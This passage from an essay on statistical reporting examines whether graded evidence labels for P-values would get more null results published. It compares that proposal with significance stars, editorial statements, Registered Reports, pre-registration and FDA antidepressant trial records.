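The Gould trial fails this test because its 90% interval runs from about −5 to 45. A much larger trial might have an estimate of 1 point and a 90% interval from −3 to 5. It would pass, with a P-value against zero of about 0.7. Both trials would be labelled "little or no evidence", although the larger one rules out any difference that doctors care about and the Gould trial rules out very little. An even larger trial might find a difference of 2 points, with P = 0.01 and a 90% interval from 0.7 to 3.3. That difference would probably be real but too small to matter.

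Researchers in a new field may have no good basis for choosing the range. If they can't justify one, they can still report the interval and let readers apply their own range.

A null result from a high-powered study does not necessarily show that the effect is absent. Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016) gives an example. Suppose a test is used to check whether an average exceeds 12. The standard error is 0.2, and the result is significant if the observed average is above 12.4. If the true average is 12.6, the test has 84% power. The observed average is 12.35, which is not significant. But 12.35 is closer to 12.6 than to 12, and it is about twice as probable if the true average is 12.6 than if it is 12.

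Mayo's remedy is to ask which true effects would very probably have given a lower P-value than the one obtained. In the Gould trial, a true advantage of 45 points would have given a lower P-value about 95% of the time, so the data are evidence that the advantage is smaller than 45 points. This is also the upper end of the trial's 90% interval.

A graded label is therefore fair shorthand when the analysis was planned, the power was reasonable and the P-value is well below 0.01. "Weak" and "moderate" are hard to interpret without knowing the study's power. "Little or no evidence" is the least informative label, because it covers both a study that convincingly shows an effect is negligible and a study too small to find a large one. Readers need the estimate and its interval to tell these apart.

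## How could graded wording bring more null results into print?

Even a rough label might be worth having if it got more null results published, a possibility Amrhein and Greenland raise in their 2022 letter. With the ecologists' wording, an author could describe a larger P-value as "weak" or "little" evidence instead of "statistically nonsignificant". They think this "could help bring more of the larger P values into the published literature", but they offer an argument for it and no data.

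### Where the claim comes from

Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017) had made the argument at greater length five years earlier, in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*. They blame selective reporting partly on long-standing confusion about what a null result means. Fisher's early advice was to ignore results that missed the 5% level. Neyman and Pearson allowed a researcher to accept the null hypothesis, in the sense of acting as if it were true. Many statisticians now recommend suspending judgement instead, so a researcher with a null result has nothing to conclude and is often blamed for collecting too little data. People usually don't want to report a result without discussing what might follow from it, so the study goes unpublished.

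The three biologists wanted researchers to drop the threshold and the word "significant", and to treat every P-value as graded evidence against the null hypothesis. In their view "larger p-values need to gain reputation", and smaller ones need to lose some. But they rejected any scale with fixed steps between strong, moderate and weak evidence. The ecologists' scale has four such steps, one at 0.05. The 2022 letter therefore applies an argument for removing thresholds to a proposal that keeps them.

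Amrhein and colleagues concede that journals wanting only small P-values will probably keep publishing only those. They are still optimistic, because many authors already avoid calling results simply significant or nonsignificant. They cite a search of more than 1,500 psychology papers, in which over half of the articles from 2000 and 2010 described at least one P-value as "marginally significant" or something similar.

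### Authors, editors and readers

Graded wording might lead authors to write up more null results by giving them a conclusion to report. Some surely stay silent now because they lack one, but most of the researchers who told Franco and colleagues why they had not written up their null results had seen no chance of publication. Graded wording would help these researchers only if they expected it to make editors more willing to publish.

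Ecologists also seem able to report individual null results. In *The significance gap*, Žanko and Culina analysed 26,547 estimates from 359 papers published in five prominent journals between 2018 and 2020. Only 49.7% of the estimates were significant, but 98.9% of the papers had at least one that was. Žanko and Culina infer that a study needs one significant result to get published and can then report null results freely. The 98.9% figure doesn't strongly support this, since the median paper had 30 estimates and would almost certainly include a significant one anyway. If they are right, though, relabelling individual results would not address the main problem, which is that studies with only null results go unpublished.

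Graded wording might lead editors and reviewers to stop using 0.05 as a cutoff. That would bring more null results into print if they now react to the cutoff itself, but not if they prefer stronger evidence in general. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) simulates two publication rules that illustrate the difference. Under the "sharp" rule, journals publish every significant result and 10% of the others. Under the "smooth" rule, the probability of publication is e^(−8.45P), which is 66% at P = 0.05, 43% at P = 0.1 and about 1.5% at P = 0.5. The smooth rule has no cutoff, but when there is no true effect, journals still publish significant results at ten times the rate of null ones on average, as they do under the sharp rule.

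The cutoff could also move instead of disappearing. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* examines more than 600 empirical papers from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and finds that, until about 1990, the journal had too many results that only just reached the 10% level. An editor who learned to accept "weak evidence" might well draw the line at 10% again, since the graded label changes to "little or no evidence" at that point.

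Readers might come to value null results, for example as material for pooled analyses, which would give editors a reason to print them. This assumes that readers distinguish one large P-value from another. Amrhein and colleagues cite a survey that asked researchers how confident they would be, at various P-values, that a treatment worked. Average confidence fell steeply as P rose to about 0.1, then stayed level up to 0.9. Amrhein and colleagues take this as a sign that people are ready to read P-values as graded evidence. The survey also suggests that people treat all P-values above 0.1 alike, much as the graded scale does.

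Which results readers and journals value may depend more on the topic than on the wording. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) estimated that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as other results. In research on whether mass deworming increases children's weight, they found signs that null results were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no preference either way.

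Amrhein and colleagues hope to get some negative results into print "by allowing them to be positive". Lakens warns that if any P-value below 1 can count as at least some evidence for an effect, no result can ever count against an effect. Amrhein and colleagues accept that P-values from ordinary tests can't support a null hypothesis, and recommend other methods for that, such as equivalence tests.

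### How many null results would count as weak evidence?

"Weak evidence" is the only label on the scale that makes a null result sound clearly better than before, and it applies only to P-values from 0.05 to 0.1. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many null results fall in that range.

Suppose 500 studies test an effect that does not exist and another 500 test a real effect with 50% power. P-values are spread evenly when there is no effect, so 5% of the first group will have a P-value between 0.05 and 0.1. If errors are normally distributed, 12.4% of the second group will too. Suppose also that 90% of significant results and 30% of null results are now published, and that graded wording raises the rate to 90% for results with P-values between 0.05 and 0.1. These assumptions are illustrative and not based on data from any field.

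| Result | No true effect | Real effect | Total | Published now | Published with the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 25 | 250 | 275 | 248 | 248 |
| Weak evidence | 25 | 62 | 87 | 26 | 78 |
| Little or no evidence | 450 | 188 | 638 | 191 | 191 |

About 508 of the 725 null results are initially missing from the literature. Graded wording brings 52 of them into print, or about 10%. Even if journals published every result in the weak band, only 12% of the missing results would appear, because that band contains 12% of the null results.

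The published estimates would hardly improve either. In the earlier example of a programme with a true effect of 10 points and a published average of about 12, treating weak results like significant ones would lower that average only to about 11.7. The additional studies narrowly miss significance, so their estimates are nearly as large as those of the significant studies, and the smallest estimates remain unpublished.

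### What happens with other inputs

The 10% depends mainly on how many of the tested effects are real and on how much power the studies have. Berner and Amrhein (2022), in *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, cite an average power of 24% to detect small effects, across 44 reviews in the social, behavioural and biological sciences. Hartig and Barraquand used about 10% and 80% as examples of poor and good power. With the same publication rates as before, the wording would recover these shares of the missing null results:

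| Share of tested effects that are real | 10% power | 24% power | 50% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| 80% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| 100% | 7% | 12% | 21% | 33% |

When most of the tested effects are absent, power makes little difference, because most null results come from studies where there is no effect to find, and only about one in 19 of those results falls in the weak band. When most effects are real and power is good, null results more often just miss significance, so the label applies to a larger share of them, but there are fewer null results overall. In the bottom right corner of the table, only 200 of the 1,000 studies have null results, and the wording would add 46 of them to the literature.

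Different publication rates can lower the 10% in the main example more easily than they can raise it. If journals published only 3% of null results, in line with the thirty-to-one preference that Andrews and Kasy estimated, the 10% would become 11%. With the rates that Franco and colleagues found, 62% for strong results and 21% for null ones, it would be about 6%, because the publication rate for the weak band could rise only to 62%.

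The main example probably overstates the gain in another way too, because it assumes that journals now treat P = 0.06 no better than P = 0.6. So many psychologists already write "marginally significant" that some results just short of significance must be getting published. Suppose that 60% of results in the weak band and 26% in the lowest band now reach print, for an overall rate of about 30% among null results. Raising the weak band's rate to 90% would then recover only 5% of the unpublished null results.

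None of this accounts for P-hacking. If "weak evidence" became respectable, a researcher with P = 0.08 might report it instead of looking for an analysis that brings it below 0.05. The literature would then have one more null result but the same number of papers. But the results that Brodeur, Lé and colleagues found missing from economics journals had P-values between 0.10 and 0.25. Those would get the lowest label on the graded scale, so researchers would still be tempted to look for an analysis that earns a higher one.

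### Could the wording change norms?

Defenders of the claim can reply that the calculation assumes "little or no evidence" is no easier to publish than "nonsignificant", whereas Amrhein and Greenland expect both new labels to help. If researchers stopped sorting studies into successes and failures, more studies might reach print at every P-value. The lowest band contains so many studies that raising its publication rate from 30% to 38% would add about 52, as many as raising the weak band's rate from 30% to 90%.

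*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* similarly argues for reporting estimates and intervals, because researchers who think in intervals would judge negligible and important effects by the same standards. The argument is more convincing for intervals than for labels, since none of the five labels can indicate that an effect is negligible.

Norms in the field had barely changed before the ecologists made their proposal. More than 800 scientists had supported a 2019 commentary called "Retire statistical significance". Berner and Amrhein then checked 48 randomly chosen papers from the 2020 volume of the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, and all of them still used the 0.05 threshold. Of the 41 that described a null result in words, 26 wrongly claimed that there was no effect. Some authors had probably finished their work before the commentary appeared, and none could have read the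 2021 proposal. The survey therefore shows how far norms had to change, but it doesn't test whether the proposed wording can change them.

To test whether norms had changed, someone would need to compare studies from a field or funder that had adopted the wording with studies from one that had not, using lists drawn up before the results were known. If norms had changed, researchers would write up, and journals would publish, more of the studies whose main result had P well above 0.1, such as 0.3 or 0.6. The comparison would also have to rule out other reforms made at the same time, such as Registered Reports, which could produce the same increase. If only results in the weak band were published more often, and published results became scarce just above 0.1, the cutoff would have moved to 0.1 rather than disappeared.

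## What happened when the presentation of results changed?

Such a comparison would have to follow whole studies for years. Journals and researchers have tried smaller changes to how they present results, such as removing significance stars from tables or printing standard errors instead of P-values. None of these changes is graded wording, though some are closer to it than others. The most informative test, an experiment with 480 economists, suggests that the way a null result is presented matters a little, but much less than the fact that it is null.

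### Articles with and without stars

Economists have long used stars to grade their results. In a typical regression table, one star marks an estimate with P below 0.10, two stars mark P below 0.05 and three mark P below 0.01. An estimate with only one star therefore has a P-value between 0.05 and 0.10, the same range as "weak evidence" on the ecologists' scale.

*Star Wars*, by Brodeur and colleagues, examined 641 articles, more than half of which used stars or bold type to highlight low P-values. The articles without this highlighting had a much smaller shortage of P-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and a much smaller surplus just below 0.05. The economists call the surplus "inflation" and compare an author who leaves out the stars to a central bank that commits to low inflation.

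They also explain that the same difference could appear even if stars influenced nobody, because authors choose whether to use stars and may leave them out when they have little use for them. For example, one author may have estimates ten times as large as their standard errors, while another has estimates close to zero and presents that as the finding. Neither needs stars or has a P-value near 0.05 to push below that threshold. The pattern was also weaker in papers by tenured and older researchers and in papers based on experiments. If those papers use fewer stars, part of the difference comes from the type of author or study rather than from the stars.

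The star scale offers a hint about the effect of graded wording. Economists already give a star to P-values between 0.05 and 0.10. If a label were enough to make these results respectable, economics should have little surplus of P-values below 0.05, but it has a clear one. Brodeur and colleagues note that economists treat 10% as the first hurdle. The missing P-values lie just above 0.10, but the surplus appears below 0.05, so many researchers were apparently not satisfied with one star. A defender of graded wording could answer that economists read one star as "significant at the 10% level", which is still a verdict, whereas "weak evidence" is a description.

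### When the American Economic Association removed the stars

In mid-2016, all American Economic Association journals stopped printing significance stars in regression tables. According to *Media Stars* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2025), the Association acted because of the findings in *Star Wars*. The rule applied even to authors who wanted to keep the stars, so it is a better test than a comparison of authors' own choices. Authors could still avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere.

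Naguib (2025), in *P-hacking and Significance Stars*, examined the rule with a difference-in-difference design, which compares the change in journals that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in journals that did not. Suppose the share of results near the 5% threshold that were just significant fell from 56% to 52% in the Association's journals and from 56% to 54% in the others. The policy's estimated effect would be 2 of the 4 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Naguib also ran a set of tests for irregularities in the distribution of P-values that P-hacking could cause.

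Naguib found no statistically significant effect on P-hacking or publication bias. Without an estimate and interval, this null result doesn't show that the stars were harmless. In a working paper with the same title, Naguib (2024) had reported some reduction in the bunching just past the 5% threshold and called the effect modest. The analysis may have changed between versions, but a small estimated reduction with an interval that includes zero would fit both descriptions.

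A study of this kind can easily miss a small effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four comparison groups had 1,000 results near the threshold, about half of them just significant. The 95% interval for the policy's effect would extend about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the study would usually miss a true reduction of 2 points. Shrinking that margin to 2 points would require nearly 10,000 results in each group, and more in practice, because results from the same article tend to be similar.

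Removing stars is also quite different from graded wording, because it takes labels away instead of adding them. It hides very little, because about 85% of the tests in *Star Wars* appeared as an estimate with its standard error, and an economist can quickly see whether the estimate is roughly twice the standard error. So a reviewer who cared about the 5% significance threshold in 2015 could still apply it in 2017.

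These comparisons also do not measure whether more null results get published, because they look for distortions among the tests in published articles. Only 2% of the articles examined in *Star Wars* reported null results alone, and another 13% reported a mixture of null and positive results. If removing the stars had led a few more researchers to write up null studies, the extra papers would hardly have changed the distribution.

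### The same null result with and without a P-value

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) came closer in *The Null Result Penalty* by randomly varying how individual studies were presented. They recruited 480 researchers from 200 leading economics institutions and showed each of them four invented studies, loosely based on real papers. In one, 594 of 1,188 low-income students in Texas received $8,000 towards college. Some respondents read that the money raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both versions, so the null result was as precise as the significant one.

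Respondents then estimated the chance that a particular journal would eventually publish the study. Their estimates were 14.1 percentage points lower for a null result (95% interval 11.9 to 16.2), a fall of about a quarter, from roughly 57% to 42%. For comparison, when the result was significant, their estimates were about 4 points lower if the study came from a lower-ranked university and nearly 5 points lower if PhD students had carried it out.

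Chopra and colleagues also varied how they reported the uncertainty. Some respondents saw a P-value beside each estimate and others saw the standard error. Anyone who knows the estimate can work out one from the other, so both groups had essentially the same information. But the penalty for a null result was 3.7 points larger with P-values (about 16 points, compared with 12). The confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.6 points smaller to 7.9 points larger, and P is 0.092, which counts as weak evidence on the graded scale.

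After each study, respondents also rated either its quality or its importance, and guessed how other researchers would rate it. The table gives these penalties in standard deviations of the ratings.

| What respondents judged | Penalty for a null result | Extra penalty with P-values (95% interval) | P-value for the extra penalty | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of publication | 14.1 points | 3.7 points (−0.6 to 7.9) | 0.092 | Weak evidence |
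| Quality, own rating | 0.37 | 0.34 (0.10 to 0.58) | 0.005 | Strong evidence |
| Quality, others' expected rating | 0.46 | 0.36 (0.13 to 0.60) | 0.003 | Strong evidence |
| Importance, own rating | 0.33 | 0.02 (−0.19 to 0.24) | About 0.85 | Little or no evidence |
| Importance, others' expected rating | 0.42 | −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.17) | About 0.66 | Little or no evidence |

Reporting p-values seems to have lowered respondents' opinion of how well a null study was done, with no clear effect on how important they thought its question was. The lower opinion is hard to justify, since the format of one number has no bearing on a study's quality.

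The labels in the last column depend partly on the main analysis's adjustment for how generous each respondent's ratings are overall. Chopra and colleagues also report a version without that adjustment, in which the estimates differ only a little but some labels change. The extra publication penalty is 5.0 points with P at about 0.04, so its label rises from "weak" to "moderate". The label for the extra penalty in respondents' own quality ratings falls from "strong" to "moderate", and the label for the one in others' expected ratings falls from "strong" to "weak".

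### How close the experiment comes to graded wording

The economists saw numbers without verbal labels, so the experiment did not test graded wording directly. Its invented null results are still relevant because their P-values, between 0.64 and 0.83, all fall in the lowest band of the graded scale, as those of most null results do.

The ecologists' wording keeps the P-value beside the estimate, so it resembles the version of the experiment with the larger penalty. The standard-error version is closer to the language of compatibility that Amrhein and Greenland prefer, but about 12 of the 16 points of the penalty remained even in that version. If dropping P-values raised the actual publication rate of null results by 3.7 points, about 27 more studies would be published in the earlier example of 1,000, or 5% of the missing null results.

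Researchers could easily adapt the design to test the labels. Every respondent could see the same estimate, standard error and P-value, with the result randomly described as either "not statistically significant" or "little or no evidence". Adding a study with P = 0.07 would show whether respondents view a result more favourably when it is called "weak evidence", and adding one with P = 0.12 would show whether the penalty now starts at 0.1.

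Two other findings suggest that labels would leave much of the problem unsolved. Some of the descriptions included a forecast by experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, the null penalty was 6.3 points larger than with no forecast (interval 1.1 to 11.4). When they had predicted almost no effect, the penalty was not clearly different from that with no forecast. A null result that contradicts the experts ought to be more informative than one they predicted, but respondents expected it to be harder to publish. A graded label depends only on the P-value, so both results would get the same label.

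In a smaller experiment, 95 PhD students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated null results 1.27 standard deviations lower, although the true precision was identical. Many readers apparently take "not significant" to mean "noisy". "Little or no evidence" could easily encourage the same mistake, since it covers both precise and imprecise studies.

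The experiment has limits. Only 3.4% of the 14,087 economists invited to the main survey completed it, and they judged invented studies with nothing at stake. The penalty was similar among the respondents who had been journal editors, but there were only about 67 of them. Real editors may also be less hostile to null results than respondents assume, since Brodeur and colleagues found that peer review at one economics journal had little overall effect on the distribution of test results. Beliefs about journals still matter, because many researchers never write up a null result that they expect journals to reject.

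Chopra and colleagues recommend reporting standard errors, which might counteract mistakes in statistical reasoning, and giving reviewers better guidance on how informative null results can be. They also see value in reviewing studies before the results are known, as in a Registered Report.

### What happened to the weak evidence

Later accounts presented the 3.7-point estimate with more certainty. The 2022 working paper gives its interval and P-value in the introduction. Chopra (2023), a summary also called *The Null Result Penalty*, repeats the estimate without either and presents it as showing that how researchers communicate uncertainty matters in practice. Chopra and colleagues (2024) state simply in the abstract of the published article that the penalty is larger with P-values.

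The quality ratings support that sentence better than the publication estimate does, so it has some basis. But someone who reads only the abstract can't tell that the result for publication, which was the main outcome, is uncertain. Graded wording such as "There was weak evidence that P-values increased the publication penalty" could help, because it is short enough for an abstract and preserves the doubt. It would make the report more accurate, which is worthwhile even if it doesn't affect which studies get published.

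### A journal without P-values

In 2015 the editors of the psychology journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* went much further than the economists and banned P-values and confidence intervals. In *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology After Their p-Value Ban*, Fricker, Burke and colleagues (2019) examined the 31 articles that the journal published in 2016. They found several cases in which authors claimed more than their data would have supported under a test of statistical significance. Readers would mostly have been unable to notice this, because the articles left out the necessary information.

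Under such a rule, a null result can be published as a positive one. The Gould trial's report could have stated only that elastic bandages healed 20 percentage points more patients. Anyone pooling the trials would at least have the estimate, but without a standard error or an interval they wouldn't know how much weight to give it. Graded wording carries less of this risk as long as authors print the P-value and the interval beside the label. A review of 31 articles with no comparison journal can't show whether the ban led to more null studies being published.

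### Informal grading in published papers

Researchers also grade results that narrowly miss statistical significance, even without an official scale. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Pritschet, Powell and Horne, 2016), the search of psychology papers that Amrhein and colleagues cite, found that psychologists became much more likely to call a result "marginally significant" between 1970 and 2010.

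The habit is common in medicine too. Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years*, searched for 505 phrases that present a result as almost significant. About 9% of the trials contained at least one, and the overall share stayed stable from 1990 to 2020. In a sample of the P-values behind these phrases, about two-thirds were between 0.05 and 0.15.

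Medicine has therefore had an informal label for weak evidence for at least three decades, and selective publication has persisted. That persistence makes it less likely that the label has a large effect on publication, at least for results that narrowly miss significance. Some trials that used the label might have remained unpublished without it, but a search of published papers can't show how many.

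The informal phrases can also exaggerate the evidence. One of the more common ones was "a strong trend", although a result with P = 0.06 would count as weak evidence on the graded scale. "Marginally significant" is ambiguous, because a reader may think the result only just passed the test when it failed. A fixed scale would improve on this by preventing authors from choosing the most flattering phrase for each result. But they could still describe a result that narrowly missed significance as evidence for their hypothesis while saying little about a result of the same size in the other direction.

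### Attention outside the journals

Authors also have reasons outside journals' control to prefer significant results. In *Media Stars*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 10,404 test results from the abstracts of 2,796 articles published between 2016 and 2022 in the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They matched each result to its article's Altmetric score, which combines mentions in news reports, social media, blogs and policy documents.

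Results with P just below 0.05 received 60% to 110% more attention than results just above it, depending on the method. In one comparison, results with P between 0.03 and 0.05 had attention scores about 61% higher than results with P between 0.05 and 0.07. On the graded scale, these two groups would be "moderate" and "weak" evidence.

About 70% of the results appeared in the abstracts as confidence intervals without an exact P-value. The pooled analysis does not show whether the jump is as large for those results as for the rest. If it is, somebody between the abstract and the public is still using the intervals to classify results as significant or not. It may be the authors, in the conclusions they write beneath the numbers.

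The comparison is observational, and most articles contributed several P-values but had only one score. Brodeur and colleagues argue that selective publication should make their estimates too low, because a study that narrowly misses significance probably needs some other appeal to get into a leading journal. But authors who work hard to get a result under 0.05 may also work hard to publicise it. The pattern was much weaker for randomised trials. Across all P-values, significant results from trials received about 12% more attention than nonsignificant ones (interval roughly −7% to 31%), compared with 44% in the full sample.

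During these years, the *New England Journal of Medicine* began to require estimates and intervals in place of P-values where researchers had not planned in advance how to adjust for running many tests. Significant results in that journal received about 19% more attention than the others, compared with 40% in the *BMJ* and 76% in *The Lancet*. This is weak evidence that the new guidelines narrowed the gap, because the interval for the 19% runs from about −7% to 45% and the figure combines articles from before and after the change.

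Some universities and funders consider attention scores when deciding on jobs and grants. A researcher who works for one of them would have a reason to prefer P = 0.04 to P = 0.06 even if every journal treated the two alike.

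## Which other measures have got null results published?

Three measures can help get null results published, even when everyone involved would have preferred a statistically significant result. A journal can agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result, a public registry can show that the study exists, and a law can require its sponsor to release the findings. The evidence for these measures is stronger than the evidence for graded wording, although most of it comes from comparing studies or periods that also differed in other ways.

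### A statement from the editors

The easiest measure is for editors to announce that they want good null results. In February 2015, the editors of eight health economics journals issued an *Editorial statement on negative findings*, which said that well-designed studies of important questions have merit whether or not they reject the null hypothesis. The editors also promised to remind reviewers of this whenever they invited them to review a paper. Reviewers who used to reject null results because editors seemed to dislike them would no longer have that reason, and authors who expected a rejection might write the paper after all. But the statement isn't binding, and editors still see the results before they decide whether to publish.

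*Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings* (Blanco-Perez and Brodeur, 2019) compared five of these journals with two economics journals that had made no such statement. The table gives the share of tests significant at the 5% level.

| Journals | Submitted and published before the statement | Submitted before, published after | Submitted and published after |
|---|---|---|---|
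| Health economics | 55.5% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Comparison | 47.1% | 53.8% | 53.0% |

The share of significant tests in health economics journals fell by 18 percentage points relative to the comparison journals (95% interval about 3 to 33), which is moderate evidence on the graded scale. A third of that difference comes from a rise in the comparison journals, which may reflect growing competition to publish. If that rise was specific to those two journals, the 12-point fall in health economics is the better estimate.

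The middle column, which covers papers submitted before the statement appeared, helps to explain the fall. The statement could not have attracted null results to this group that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The share of significant tests still dropped, probably because editors and reviewers had become more willing to accept null results. Their attitudes may already have been changing when they wrote the statement.

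For later papers, the statement could have just drawn null results away from other journals. To test this, Blanco-Perez and Brodeur examined 94 working papers in health economics and found that the share of significant tests fell from 44% in 2014 to 38% in 2018. This suggests that health economists were also producing more null results, but the check had no comparison group and was not planned in advance.

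The study's main weakness is that it counted tests rather than studies, and the average health economics article had about 54 tests. It therefore can't show how many studies with only null results got published. Even so, the estimate is more encouraging than anything that followed when significance stars were removed.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

The results of a Registered Report don't affect whether a journal publishes it. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the procedure, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer. Researchers submit the introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study can answer it, and they can ask for changes before the study starts. If the editor grants "in-principle acceptance", the journal must publish the finished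 article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods and discuss the results appropriately. They can add exploratory analyses at the end.

If a journal accepts a paper before the study starts, the researchers know it will take the paper even if the result is null. This addresses the most common reason the TESS researchers gave for not writing up null results. It also prevents reviewers from marking down a study's methods because they dislike its results, as the orthopaedic reviewers did.

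*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first hypothesis in each of 152 randomly chosen standard articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Suppose standard studies would also support 44% of their hypotheses if nobody selected or P-hacked the results. To reach 96%, journals would have to publish every positive study and only about 3% of the others. That is far below the 21% publication rate for null results in TESS, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole gap. P-hacking and rewriting hypotheses to fit the data could explain some of it. The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses, since researchers might choose a Registered Report when they doubt an effect is real, for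 example to repeat a disputed experiment.

Parapsychology provides an unusual check because most scientists believe the effects it studies do not exist. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers from an early journal in the field that published both Registered Reports and ordinary papers. In the Registered Reports, 8.4% of tests were significant (interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in the other papers. If psychic effects do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant, which is consistent with the rate in the Registered Reports but not with the rate in the other papers. Differences in topic did not explain the gap.

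In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard articles and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Matching can make the topics similar, but it can't ensure that the authors were equally confident of finding an effect.

The extra null results probably do not come from poor research. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable articles, half of them by the same lead authors. The Registered Reports appeared to be of higher quality. Only random assignment could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the researchers and questions it attracts. The Center proposed such an experiment in its *Randomized Trial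 of Registered Reports* (2022).

In-principle acceptance binds the journal, but researchers can still abandon the study or choose not to finish the paper. Registered Reports also can't help with null results from studies that are already complete. The larger limitation is that few researchers use them. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that only 10% of 2,006 recent sports science articles reported any pre-registration, which takes less work than a Registered Report.

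Even with low uptake, Registered Reports could add almost as many null results to the literature as graded wording. In the earlier example of 1,000 studies, graded wording got 52 null results published under generous assumptions. If a tenth of the studies were instead Registered Reports, and 90% of those were published regardless of their results, the literature would gain about 44 null results. These would include results with P = 0.6 as often as results with P = 0.06.

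### Announcing a study in advance

Ordinary pre-registration does not change how the decision to publish is made. Researchers state at least what they intend to measure, and some attach a detailed analysis plan naming the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical tests. If no article follows, an outsider can ask what happened to the study.

*Study preregistration* reports that a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit contained 53 studies designed to test a hypothesis, 38 of which had posted results. Without the registry, outsiders would not have known to look for the other 15, but the results of those studies were still missing, perhaps in some cases because the studies were unfinished.

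*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined the randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published between 2018 and 2021. The 314 articles contained 15,992 tests. In 83 articles, the trials had been registered before they ended, and in 44 of those the registration included an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues used Andrews and Kasy's method to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a null one.

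| Articles | Chance of publication for a significant result, relative to a null result |
|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered | 1.65 |
| Pre-registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |
| Pre-registered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |

Registration alone seems to have made no difference, possibly in part because many entries were vague. An author who registers "health outcomes" can later report whichever outcome showed an effect, while one who registers "incidence of cardiac arrest" has less choice.

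Part of the contrast between registered articles with and without plans comes from the high ratio for those without, so it is weaker evidence for plans than it first appears. A brief registry entry is very unlikely to make researchers more selective than no entry, so the researchers in these groups probably differed in other ways, which may also explain why those with plans did better. Near the 5% threshold, results from articles with plans were about 10 percentage points less likely to be just significant than results from registered articles without plans, but they were not clearly different from results in unregistered articles. Brodeur and colleagues call the analysis of plans exploratory and warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory.

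In psychology, where pre-registration normally includes an analysis plan, *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones and did not find a lower share of positive results among the pre-registered ones. This differs sharply from the results for Registered Reports. Both formats require a plan, but the researcher and the journal still decide whether to publish an ordinary pre-registered study after seeing its results.

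All these comparisons are based mainly on published articles, so they can't show how many registered studies were never published. They also can't show how many researchers published a null result because the public knew about the study.

### The antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its phase II and III trials, which test the drug in patients. The FDA also receives each trial's plan before the trial begins, so the company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or quietly change the main outcome. But the company can decide which results to send to a journal. The FDA's reviews of approved drugs are public, so researchers can compare them with the published articles.

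In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated it for 30 trials of four newer drugs. A trial counts as positive here if the FDA found the drug clearly better than a placebo on the planned main outcome. The effect sizes are differences between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

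| Outcome | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials published as positive | 36 of 37 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published as not positive | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials published in conflict with the FDA's finding | 11 of 37 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials not published | 22 of 37 | 6 of 15 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |

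Of the 51 published trials of the older drugs, 47 looked positive. The FDA had judged only half of all 74 trials positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that using the FDA's data lowered the estimated effect by about 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac), but by about 40% for mirtazapine and nefazodone.

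Companies could turn a null result into a positive article without falsifying anything. Two trials of desvenlafaxine, one of the newer drugs, each had a null result on the planned analysis. The manufacturer's researchers published them only in a combined paper, which handled dropouts with a different method and found a significant effect. The abstract gave the significant result, while the individual trials' null results first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned analysis, the effect was 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

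Clear reporting of non-positive trials rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones, but it varied by drug. All five such trials of vortioxetine and levomilnacipran, both approved in 2013, appeared as null results, compared with only two of ten for desvenlafaxine and vilazodone, approved in 2008 and 2011. The FDA had records of seven vilazodone trials. Journals published the two positive ones but not the other five, although a later review article called those five "astonishingly unfavorable".

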